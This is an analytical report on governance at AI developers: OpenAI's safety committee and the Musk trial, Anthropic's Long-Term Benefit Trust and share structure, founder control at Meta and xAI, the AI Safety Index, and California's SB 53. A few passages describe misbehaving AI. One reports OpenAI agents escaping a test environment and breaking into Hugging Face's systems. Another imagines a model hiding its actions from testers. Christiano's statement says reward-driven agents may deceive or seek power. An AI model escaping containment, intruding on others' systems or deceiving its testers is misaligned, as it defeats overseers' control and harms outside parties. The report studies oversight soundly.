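Most of what the public knows about how the committee has used its power came from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was not about the committee. Musk, who runs a competing AI developer, helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He later accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

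The case depended on when the alleged wrong took place, because Musk had three years to sue. OpenAI argued that he was too late, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until 2023, when he said a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. The judge twice refused to end the case on this point and left the question to the jury, according to the Daily Journal.

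On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Fortune (2026) stressed that the jury had not ruled on whether OpenAI violated its original nonprofit structure. Musk promised to appeal.

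OpenAI won without a court deciding whether it had kept its founding promise. The case shows how hard it is for a donor to challenge a gradual change. In 2019 the nonprofit still had full control and the profit caps were in place, so a lawsuit might have looked premature. By the time the change was unmistakable, the deadline to sue had passed, in the jury's view. The attorneys general were in a much better position because OpenAI wanted them not to object, and they could set conditions before the restructuring.

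Kolter testified at the trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. This is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge because nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the company lost by waiting. The company may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or because it lost nothing by waiting. Kolter described only delays, and no public record shows that the committee has ever stopped a model permanently.

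The testimony of Taylor, who chairs both boards, fits less well with the structure the states approved. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He may only have meant that the Foundation employs no researchers, which is true and reasonable. But he did not mention that the Foundation's committee is supposed to check whether the company ensures safety.

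### The committee and the incidents of 2026

Two months after the trial, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident alongside outside advisers, and that managers were regularly briefing the committee on new controls and how much those controls slowed research. OpenAI planned to take the finished review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

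All of this happened afterwards. Not For Private Gain complains that nobody has said whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs, which staff had noticed from May onwards. It may well not have known, since it relies on managers for information and the company took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack. The committee's formal powers would have covered the problem, because they extend to how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them.

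In its policy newsletter, OpenAI presented the August training slowdown as the company's own decision. It did the same with the delays to Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The committee may have demanded the slowdown and the delays, approved them or only been told about them.

The committee's members are part-time directors, so how much they can find out for themselves depends partly on staff. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. It had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly to work on its grants. If the committee lacks staff, the company is not solely to blame, because under the states' conditions the Foundation's board decides what support the Foundation reasonably needs if the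 two disagree. The board has either not asked for analysts for the committee or not disclosed that it has them.

Employees are the committee's other possible source of information. Later in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Their account is one side of a dispute. They acknowledged that other accounts were circulating and denied being the source of a leak to the press.

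If they are right about the mood among the staff, the committee has a problem whatever the reason for the dismissals. Researchers who test models learn of dangers before any director does, and they will say less if they think they could lose their jobs for speaking up. The committee could reduce that risk by interviewing safety staff privately before each major release, which its general authority over safety practices seems to allow.

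### Directors who sit on both boards

In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but nine of its directors are judging their own conduct when they consider whether the company's board has neglected safety.

Having the same directors on both boards has some advantages. They know what the company is doing without waiting for a report, and two hostile boards might have trouble agreeing in an emergency. Directors have different legal duties in each board's meetings, which is meant to address the conflict between the two roles, and OpenAI has promised annual training on how to keep those duties apart. The company's chief compliance officer helps give that training, which seems a little odd because it covers when to put the mission ahead of the company.

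Six of the ten directors also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a large OpenAI customer. The newest members, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead a bank and a financial services company that buy OpenAI's products. These ties do not break the states' conditions, which require most company directors to be independent but let the company's board decide which directors are independent.

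The two states wanted the foundation to have, by late October 2026, at least one more director besides Kolter who was not also a director of the company. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded a nonprofit that studies alignment. He also advises the US government center that tests frontier models, but he will now stay out of all model evaluations there and anything involving OpenAI.

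His appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California requires one "current" Foundation director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already on that board in October 2025, a newcomer does not qualify, and one of the longer-serving directors should have left the company's board. California's attorney general may well read the condition more loosely, since a new expert with no seat at the company serves its purpose at least as well.

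When he joined, Christiano wrote in a personal statement that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these were rough personal estimates. He gave two reasons for his concern. The first was that AI may soon do AI research by itself, and so improve faster than anyone can make it safe. The second was that developers train their agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to deceive people or seek power to get more of it.

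He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He hoped that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it slowed development where necessary and shared evidence with others. Companies rarely appoint an overseer who says publicly that they are failing at what he will oversee, and it counts in OpenAI's favor that it did. His public criticism also gives his continued presence some value to the company, because people would notice if he resigned and explained why.

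His reputation matters more than his vote. If nobody else has joined or left since September, the Foundation has 11 directors and needs six votes to replace the company's board. Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four directors who also sit on the company's board. The committee is more evenly balanced. If the four members from 2024 are still on it, it now has five, and the two independent experts need one more vote to halt a release. The other three members are all company directors, though on this committee they may consider only the mission.

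The full Foundation board could still reduce the committee's powers or replace its members, though it would have to notify the attorney general before any material change to those powers, and a fight with Kolter and Christiano would be embarrassing. The agreement does not address the staff's ability to leave for competitors, which defeated the board in 2023. A halt long enough to threaten a share offering would give staff a reason to leave.

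Aprill, who doubts that directors who sit on both boards can ignore the profits, also told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies have to disclose so little. Christiano wants the world to judge OpenAI by behavior that outsiders can verify. To meet that standard, the committee would have to publish at least which models it delayed, for how long and why.

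## Anthropic's trust and its power over the board

Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust now has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's company, whereas Anthropic's trustees are a separate body with no financial stake in Anthropic. This makes the trustees freer to conclude that Anthropic's directors are failing, but they are also further from the company's decisions, because their main power is to choose the people who supervise its executives.

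### The 2023 design

Anthropic's founders planned a body like the Trust early on. The documents for the company's first large investment round, in 2021, provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee that would elect its first director in 2023. Meanwhile, the company had lawyers and legal scholars look for weaknesses in the plan, and the Trust replaced the committee before it had elected anyone.

Anthropic justified the Trust by arguing that customers, workers and suppliers can demand better terms from a company whose conduct might hurt them, but the general public can't, because it has no contract with the company and so nothing to withhold. Becoming a public benefit corporation had not given the public power over the directors. The Trust would be a new kind of shareholder that could dismiss directors who neglected the public and had no profits of its own to protect.

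Anthropic intended the trust for extreme events. It did not expect trustees to get involved in ordinary business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually went together. Trustees might, for example, make sure the company's leaders had good reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign governments, even if that meant competitors released theirs first.

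The trustees' legal duty is less demanding than those examples suggest. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its shareholders' returns, the interests of people it affects and its public purpose. A trustee could therefore accept some extra danger for the sake of a healthy business and still fulfil that duty. OpenAI's company directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions.

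### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Besides Christiano, they were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organization; Kanika Bahl and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who led global health and development charities; and Zach Robinson, the interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees themselves. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), under the final prospectus they can appoint a trustee by majority vote for a one-year term, with no limit on renewals.

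The trustees must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint a new trustee. The company has also described new trustees as chosen "in consultation with Anthropic". These arrangements give the company a chance to object before an appointment, but not a veto. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, sits on the committee. Nasdaq rules normally require independent directors to oversee nominations, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's hold over the board makes it a "controlled company". The Trust is meant to restrain executives, but as a side effect it has allowed one of them to sit on the committee that gets advance notice of new trustees.

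By October 2026 Shah, who chairs the Trust, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. With four trustees, two can block an appointment, so a disagreement over the fifth seat could keep it empty for a long time.

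The one-year terms protect the company against a bad appointment, but they also make each trustee's position rather insecure. Executives cannot dismiss a trustee, but the other trustees can decline to renew the appointment. A trustee who wants to confront the company therefore needs the support of colleagues who may prefer to avoid conflict.

### From a minority of seats to a majority

The Trust gained its board seats gradually. Under the 2023 plan, each increase depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised, and Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic said it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design, and that a young company worked better with fewer people to satisfy. The delay left the founders and investors in control of the board while Anthropic grew from a small laboratory into one of the leading developers.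 The Trust therefore had the least power when Anthropic was building its early models, which would have mattered to anyone who thought those models were dangerous.

The Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. In April it used that right to appoint Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis (*Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors*). Directors chosen by the Trust then became a majority of the board, about a year ahead of the deadline.

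That majority did not last long. In early October, according to loops, the Trust had three directors on the board and one vacant seat. Its directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The Trust had the right to choose most of the board, but a month before the largest share offering on record it had chosen only half of the sitting directors.

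### Five classes of share

The Trust kept its four board seats after the public offering in November 2026, but the offering changed who elects the other three directors. Previously, holders of common shares elected two of them and investors with preferred shares elected one. Now shareholders elect all three in a general vote, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
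|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including elections for three directors | No |
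| T | The Trust, which has the only share | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders wanted Class F because they own so little of the company. Dario Amodei reportedly held about 2% before the offering, one of the smallest stakes of any founder to take a company public as its chief executive in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their holdings. With one vote per share, their voting power would have been small and would have shrunk as they gave shares away. Class F keeps it at 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic sells.

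No single founder controls this vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlocked over a board candidate and 70% of the Class A votes favored her, she would also receive 70% of the founders' votes and win. Public shareholders would then decide the outcome, despite the filing's warning that they will generally be unable to affect any outcome.

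The arrangement ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. At most companies this slows down a hostile buyer, who must win two annual elections to take over the board. At Anthropic a buyer could win every contested seat and still have only three directors, as long as the Trust kept its four. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and that the Trust will run it after that.

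His second claim needs explaining, since three directors cannot outvote four. But the founders include the chief executive, the president and Jared Kaplan, who reportedly approves model releases as Responsible Scaling Officer. They know far more about the business than part-time directors do, and usually decide what those directors discuss. The Trust's majority matters only when its directors are willing to overrule the founders.

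### The fourth seat

The Trust cannot fill all four of its seats alone. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, and Zinner note that the new charter requires extra approval for one seat. This gives the board a check on the Trust's choice of that director.

There is a decent argument for such a check. Without it, trustees who answer to nobody could pack the board with people who share one peculiar view of AI, and the other directors would have to accept them. A director whom both sides accept may also be more persuasive in a dispute than one the executives regard as an outsider.

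But this seat gives the Trust its majority. The Trust can fill three of the seven board seats as it pleases, and three votes are not enough to block a decision. If the board rejected every candidate for the designated seat, or took a long time to consider them, the Trust would lose its majority without anyone amending a document. The Trust's best protection is probably to settle on a candidate long before any dispute, when neither side knows which decision the extra vote will affect.

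The Trust's right to advance notice of actions that could greatly change the company helps only if the trustees have time to respond. In a week, they could call four directors but could not find and elect a new one.

### A vote on a risky model

Imagine Anthropic has finished a model that sometimes hides what it is doing from its testers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer think the safeguards are good enough. A director disagrees and proposes that the board order a three-month delay. Suppose everyone attends and the motion needs more than half the votes.

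| Directors in office | How they split | For delay | Against | Does the motion pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | The Trust's four favor delay and the other three oppose it | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Seven | One of the Trust's directors sides with the other three | 3 | 4 | No |
| Six, with one Trust seat vacant | The Trust's three favor delay and the other three oppose it | 3 | 3 | It ties |
| Six, with one Trust seat vacant | One of the other three is persuaded to favor delay | 4 | 2 | Yes |

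Even with a full board, the Trust's directors must all agree if no other director votes with them. If each of the four had a 90% chance of voting for the delay and decided independently, all four would vote for it only about 66% of the time. If one of the other three directors had a 50% chance of joining them, the chance of a delay would rise to about 80%. With that same director but one Trust seat vacant, it would fall to about 36%. Real directors talk to one another and read the same briefings, so their votes would not be independent, but the vacancy would still make a delay less likely.

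Whether the chief executive can break a tie makes no difference when the board splits 3–3 on a motion to delay a release. The charter in force before the offering let him do so. If the present charter does the same, the vote ends in a release, because Dario Amodei has already decided that the model is ready. If it doesn't, the motion fails and the release still goes ahead, because Anthropic's policy lets him and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and the board has not told them to stop.

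A Risk Report needs the board's approval if it relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models. A 3–3 vote would withhold that approval, unless the chief executive could break the tie in his own favor. The Trust must also approve in such cases, so the trustees could stop the plan themselves. This is the only case in which they vote on a release.

In all other cases, trustees who dislike the result can only change who sits on the board. They could fill the vacancy or replace a director who had voted against the delay, and the new board could vote again. This might work if the model's launch were months away, but if it were days away, the new directors would arrive too late to delay it and could only supervise the next model.

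The Trust's directors could also dismiss the chief executive if all four agreed. Dario Amodei would then be in a stronger position than Sam Altman was in November 2023, because he would still belong to the founders' company and the founders could use its votes to keep him on the board. The founders might also try to overrule the Trust.

### What trustees do between elections

Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). For instance, they do not approve changes to what Claude will refuse to do. Apart from choosing directors, their regular work is advising the board and executives on how to get the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks.

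The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on its decision to give its Mythos model only a limited release, their best-known advice to the company. If so, executives consulted them about a particular product, which is closer to the company's daily choices than the 2023 announcement led readers to expect. But this is weak evidence of influence, because the trustees may have persuaded Anthropic to limit the release or merely agreed with a plan the executives already preferred. The evidence would be much stronger if the executives had wanted a wide release and given way.

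Unlike the expert councils whose advice OpenAI and Axon ignored, Anthropic's trustees elect most of the board, which can dismiss executives. Executives know this, so they could take the trustees' advice more seriously even if the trustees never mention that power.

The board has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of models. When Anthropic filed for its offering, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Liddell. The Trust had chosen both, which is a good sign for the committee's independence from the founders. Its expertise is less impressive, since Narasimhan runs a drug company and Liddell is known for his work in business and government. But Narasimhan's experience may be useful, because a regulator can keep a profitable drug off the market until its maker proves it safe, and Anthropic has no such regulator.

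OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two specialists in AI safety, and its power to halt a release is part of an agreement with a state. Anthropic's committee has a less clearly defined role. If its two members thought a model was too dangerous to release, their surest option would be to take the matter to the full board, where they would need two more votes.

### How to change or remove the Trust

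Anthropic called the Trust an experiment, and its designers wanted a way to correct it if it went wrong. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, when the trustees would have been negotiating with people they had chosen. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

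The third route, which Anthropic called a failsafe, is the one that worries people who want the Trust to be strong. The required shareholder majority was to grow with the Trust's power, because Anthropic expected to have less need to experiment and more at stake. If shareholders could never override the trustees, a foolish or captured Trust could damage the company for decades. But because they can, the Trust is safe only while enough of them want it to be, and they might change their minds in a dispute that costs them a lot of money.

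The offering has affected who these shareholders are. An early worry was that a few big investors, such as Amazon and Google, might together reach the necessary majority. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the offering, but both hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Mowshowitz now sees the threat instead in the founders, who on his reading of the filing can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

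In some ways, the founders and staff are better holders of this power than outside investors. Many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they would understand a dispute over a model better than a pension fund would. But their careers and large fortunes are tied to the company, and the founders include the executives whom the Trust is supposed to check. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff had to threaten to leave to defeat the board. Anthropic's employees could help defeat the Trust by voting, which would be much less disruptive and so perhaps more tempting.

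Directors would still have some obligations if the Trust were removed. Under the filing, they would have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if someone outside the mission got hold of the Class T share, but those provisions leave them a great deal of freedom.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement

Sharma explains that the trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company each have a right to enforce the trust agreement. Other shareholders can do so only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power, which excludes the founders' special share and any shares belonging to trustees. They must have held that stake for a year and must keep it until the case is over.

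Hardly anyone could meet that test. Lichtenberg estimates that the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's charitable fund are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, they would be worth about $1.4 trillion. The fund, Amazon and Google hold about a third of the shares as non-voting stock. If all the rest were Class A shares, a tenth of those would cost more than $90 billion. By contrast, a shareholder needs a stake of only $2 million to sue over how the directors balance profit and the public interest.

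The high threshold protects Anthropic from investors who might sue the Trust mainly to weaken it. It also means that if the trustees stopped doing their job, and the company and founders were content with that, almost nobody could sue to make them resume it. The public has no right to enforce the agreement, whereas an elected official can enforce OpenAI's agreement with California on the public's behalf.

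### Objections to the Trust

Some critics doubt that the Trust was ever independent, because a board that included the founders picked its first five trustees. Anthropic could reply that somebody had to pick them, that a year-long search was more careful than most, and that four of the five have since left. The company's influence remains, though, because the original trustees chose the first of their successors and each later group has had the power to choose the next. Having an outside body name even one trustee would address this objection better than turnover does.

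The empty seats are harder to defend, because the vote above shows how much one vacancy can matter and the Trust had known for three years that it would need four directors. A slow search is better than a bad director, and people suited to these jobs usually have other demanding ones. But the Trust could keep a list of candidates it has already interviewed, as many boards do in case their chief executive leaves suddenly.

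For three years, outsiders also could not check much of the Trust's design. Anthropic described the failsafe in 2023 without saying how large a majority it required, so nobody outside could tell whether the Trust was nearly permanent or easy to abolish. In early October 2026, loops could only presume that the agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve it. Anthropic filed the agreement later that month, when it wanted to sell shares to the public. A private company has some reason to keep its contracts confidential, but the public could not read this one even though it existed to reassure them.

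Mowshowitz complains instead that the Trust still looks to him like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its membership supports this view. Christiano, the only original trustee who had made his career in AI alignment, has left, and the four trustees in October were experts in global health, national security, economics and physics. The directors chosen by them and their predecessors come mostly from business and government.

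Trustees do not evaluate models, which is the best reply to the objection that they lack technical expertise. They need to judge whether directors are honest, independent and brave enough to overrule a chief executive, and a former central banker may do that better than a machine learning researcher. But Anthropic's board, unlike most, might have to discuss I. J. Good's worry about machines that improve themselves. Trustees who cannot tell a serious warning from an exaggerated one will struggle to judge whether directors responded to it well. If neither the trustees nor the directors have this expertise, both depend on the employees whose work they oversee. One specialist among the five trustees, or in the vacant director's seat, would largely answer the objection.

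Fried and Reiter object that self-appointed guardians can give up investors' profits. This objection is weaker for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves, while Anthropic's trustees have to act through other people. Investors in the November offering could also read about the Trust before they bought.

### The cost of a delay

Even if a board has enough votes to delay a model, the company must be able to afford the delay. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, companies work out what a 90-day pause would cost, including continuing computing bills and broken promises to customers. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from September 30, 2026, or some $17 billion every 90 days if payments are spread evenly. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales that November. On these figures,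 it could pay its bills through a long delay, particularly since customers would keep paying for its existing models.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers might still object. Five of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside the offering already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google has agreed to provide up to another $10 billion, subject to conditions, and Broadcom offers loans to help Anthropic pay for equipment it supplies. None of them can vote on a director, just as Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023. Zinner points out that their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, though he does not claim that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

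## What outsiders can check from published governance documents

Some of the most useful facts about Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee became public only through a share filing and court testimony. When companies publish voluntarily, they tend to explain who sits on a governance body and what it is for, but leave out most of what it has done.

### What each disclosure lets a reader test

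The table ranks seven things a company could publish about an oversight body, from the least revealing to the most.

| What the company publishes | What a reader can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Members' names | Whether they have relevant expertise, and whether anyone has left | Whether they meet, or see anything important |
| Members' financial interests | Whether an objection would cost them money | Friendships, loyalties and hopes of a future job |
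| The body's charter | Whether it can halt a release or only advise | Whether it has ever used its powers |
| The founding agreement, such as a contract or trust deed | Who can change or abolish the body, and who can sue to protect it | Whether side agreements exist, and whether anyone would sue |
| The body's advice | Whether the company did what the body recommended | Whether the body saw the worst evidence |
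| Its votes | How divided the members were, and who objected | Whether they settled the result beforehand |
| Cases where the body or the company overruled the other | Who won when they disagreed | How many cases the company left out |

A published list of members is weak evidence that a governance body does anything, because a company can recruit eight respected people without giving them any work. A record of releases that the body delayed is much harder to invent, because the staff who worked on those models would know it was false.

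Outsiders can learn more from comparing several disclosures than from reading each alone. For example, they could compare the vote on Axon's drone pilot with the later list of resignations. DeepMind never named the members of its ethics board, so outsiders could not even have noticed if one left.

The ranking has exceptions. A founding agreement that lets executives abolish a body at will matters more than years of published advice they willingly followed. Publication can also make advice worse, since advisers may write for the public or leave out test results that would help an attacker. A company could avoid most of these problems by waiting a few months and then publishing only the model's name, the body's recommendation and the final decision. None of the companies in the next table appears to do this routinely.

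### Eight companies in late 2026

The table's entries on risk bodies at Meta, xAI and the two Chinese companies rely mainly on evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers.

| Company | Main bodies for AI risk | Does it name the members? | Does it publish their powers? | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee; internal Safety Advisory Group | Committee yes, group only in general terms | Mostly, but a contract on the committee's approval right is private | The OpenAI Foundation |
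| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust; Responsible Scaling Officer; a board committee | Yes | Yes, in much more detail since October 2026 | The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and the Trust elects four of seven directors |
| Google DeepMind | Two internal councils | Only the leaders | Partly | Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | Only the leaders | In outline | No single shareholder |
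| Meta | An internal governance function that reports to senior executives | Only senior executives | Partly | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | None disclosed | No | No | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |
| Alibaba Cloud | Safety teams, but no published governance structure | No | No | Alibaba Group, where a partnership of senior managers can nominate most directors |
| DeepSeek | None disclosed | No | No | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |

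Even the fuller entries have gaps. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Whether a body has that power is probably the most important fact about it, and naming two council leaders does not make up for the missing information.

The blanks for the Chinese companies should be read with more caution, because they show that outsiders cannot check the oversight but don't prove that there is none. China's binding rules require developers to register their algorithms and assess some services for security before launch, with fines of up to 5% of turnover for violations. A company that answers to a regulator in this way has less reason to publish voluntary promises. But those rules do not explicitly address the most extreme risks, and foreign readers can't see most of what a company tells the regulator.

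### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Zuckerberg has controlled Meta since before its 2012 share offering through shares with ten votes each, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Reviewers for the Index noted that Meta's safety framework gives the board no stated power over releases. Meta has an Oversight Board but has created no similar body for its AI models.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, began with a public purpose and then dropped it. Musk's company registered in Nevada in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation, the next month. In May 2024 it quietly ended that status. It went on describing itself as a benefit corporation in court papers, including in its own lawsuit against OpenAI, as late as May 2025, and the change became widely known only that August. Nobody had hidden the amended charter, but a public record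 is of little use until somebody looks it up.

The change probably hurt the public less than it seems to have, because outsiders can hardly enforce a benefit corporation's purpose. But Nevada requires benefit corporations to produce an annual report on their public benefit, which outsiders could have compared with xAI's conduct.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. The AI business was renamed SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026). SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and when it filed to sell shares to the public, it had to explain who would control it. Musk's voting power in the May filing was 85.1%, according to InvestingLive (2026). The holders of SpaceX's ten-vote shares elect 51% of its directors for as long as any such share exists, according to CII (2026), a council of large investors. Musk's overall majority lets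 him choose the rest too.

Musk has one protection that most controlling founders lack. Fortune (2026) reports that only holders of the ten-vote shares can vote to remove him as chief executive, and he holds most of those shares. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* notes that the board at other founder-led companies usually keeps the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that controlling shareholders normally rely on their power to replace the board.

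The difference could matter in an emergency. Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg in an afternoon, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and he would then have to replace them to get his job back. SpaceX's directors could not remove Musk even briefly. Musk may soon control a still larger company. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the two companies' boards have formed special committees to explore a merger.

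SpaceX's prospectus shows the limits of disclosure. It describes in detail how Musk controls the company but gives investors no way to change that.

### How the AI Safety Index grades governance

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes its Index twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, using their own weights, and the Institute averaged the grades.

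Anthropic got a B on governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the French developer Mistral all failed. The Index does not cover Microsoft.

Three of the four governance indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The other concerns the company's legal structure and whether it puts safety ahead of profit. A developer with an excellent board but no whistleblowing policy could therefore get a poor grade, though the reviewers were free to give the board more weight.

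Critics can fairly object that the Index rewards documents over conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, and that only five of the nine companies completed the survey. The Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. That is a large assumption, given that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

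A company's survey answers can matter a lot to its whistleblowing score. Google's policy scored 5.6 out of 10 and OpenAI's scored 5.4, even though OpenAI publishes its policy and Google DeepMind does not. Google had supplied details in its survey answers. In another part of the Index, companies get credit just for completing the survey.

Yet a company's conduct does affect its grade. Meta's policy scored 4.7, but reviewers marked the company down for how it treats critics. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks an order not to promote her memoir or disparage Meta. The company obtained the order by invoking an agreement she signed when she left.

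Evidence about conduct has its own bias, because it depends on what becomes public. Google's record in the Index includes a sales employee's claim of retaliation, which a British judge later dismissed. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no reported cases, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. Staff at these companies may be content or too frightened to speak, or the cases may never have reached the press.

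The governance grades are therefore a reasonable measure of how much outsiders can check, but they don't predict well which company is most likely to cause a disaster. EWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly recommends the overall scores for comparing suppliers' governance, but not for judging how safely a particular model performs.

### What the law makes companies disclose

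California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure the company carries out its safety procedures. The law does not require a safety committee, an independent director or anyone who can refuse a release, so a company that leaves every decision to its chief executive can comply by describing that arrangement accurately.

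In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the reasoning behind this approach. Companies have most of the expertise, and legislators who write detailed rules too early may lock in bad ones, so the state lets companies design their own safeguards and then checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

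The checking is the weaker part so far. In November 2026, California still faced basic questions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Ziosi argues that the state needs to get better at assessing models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

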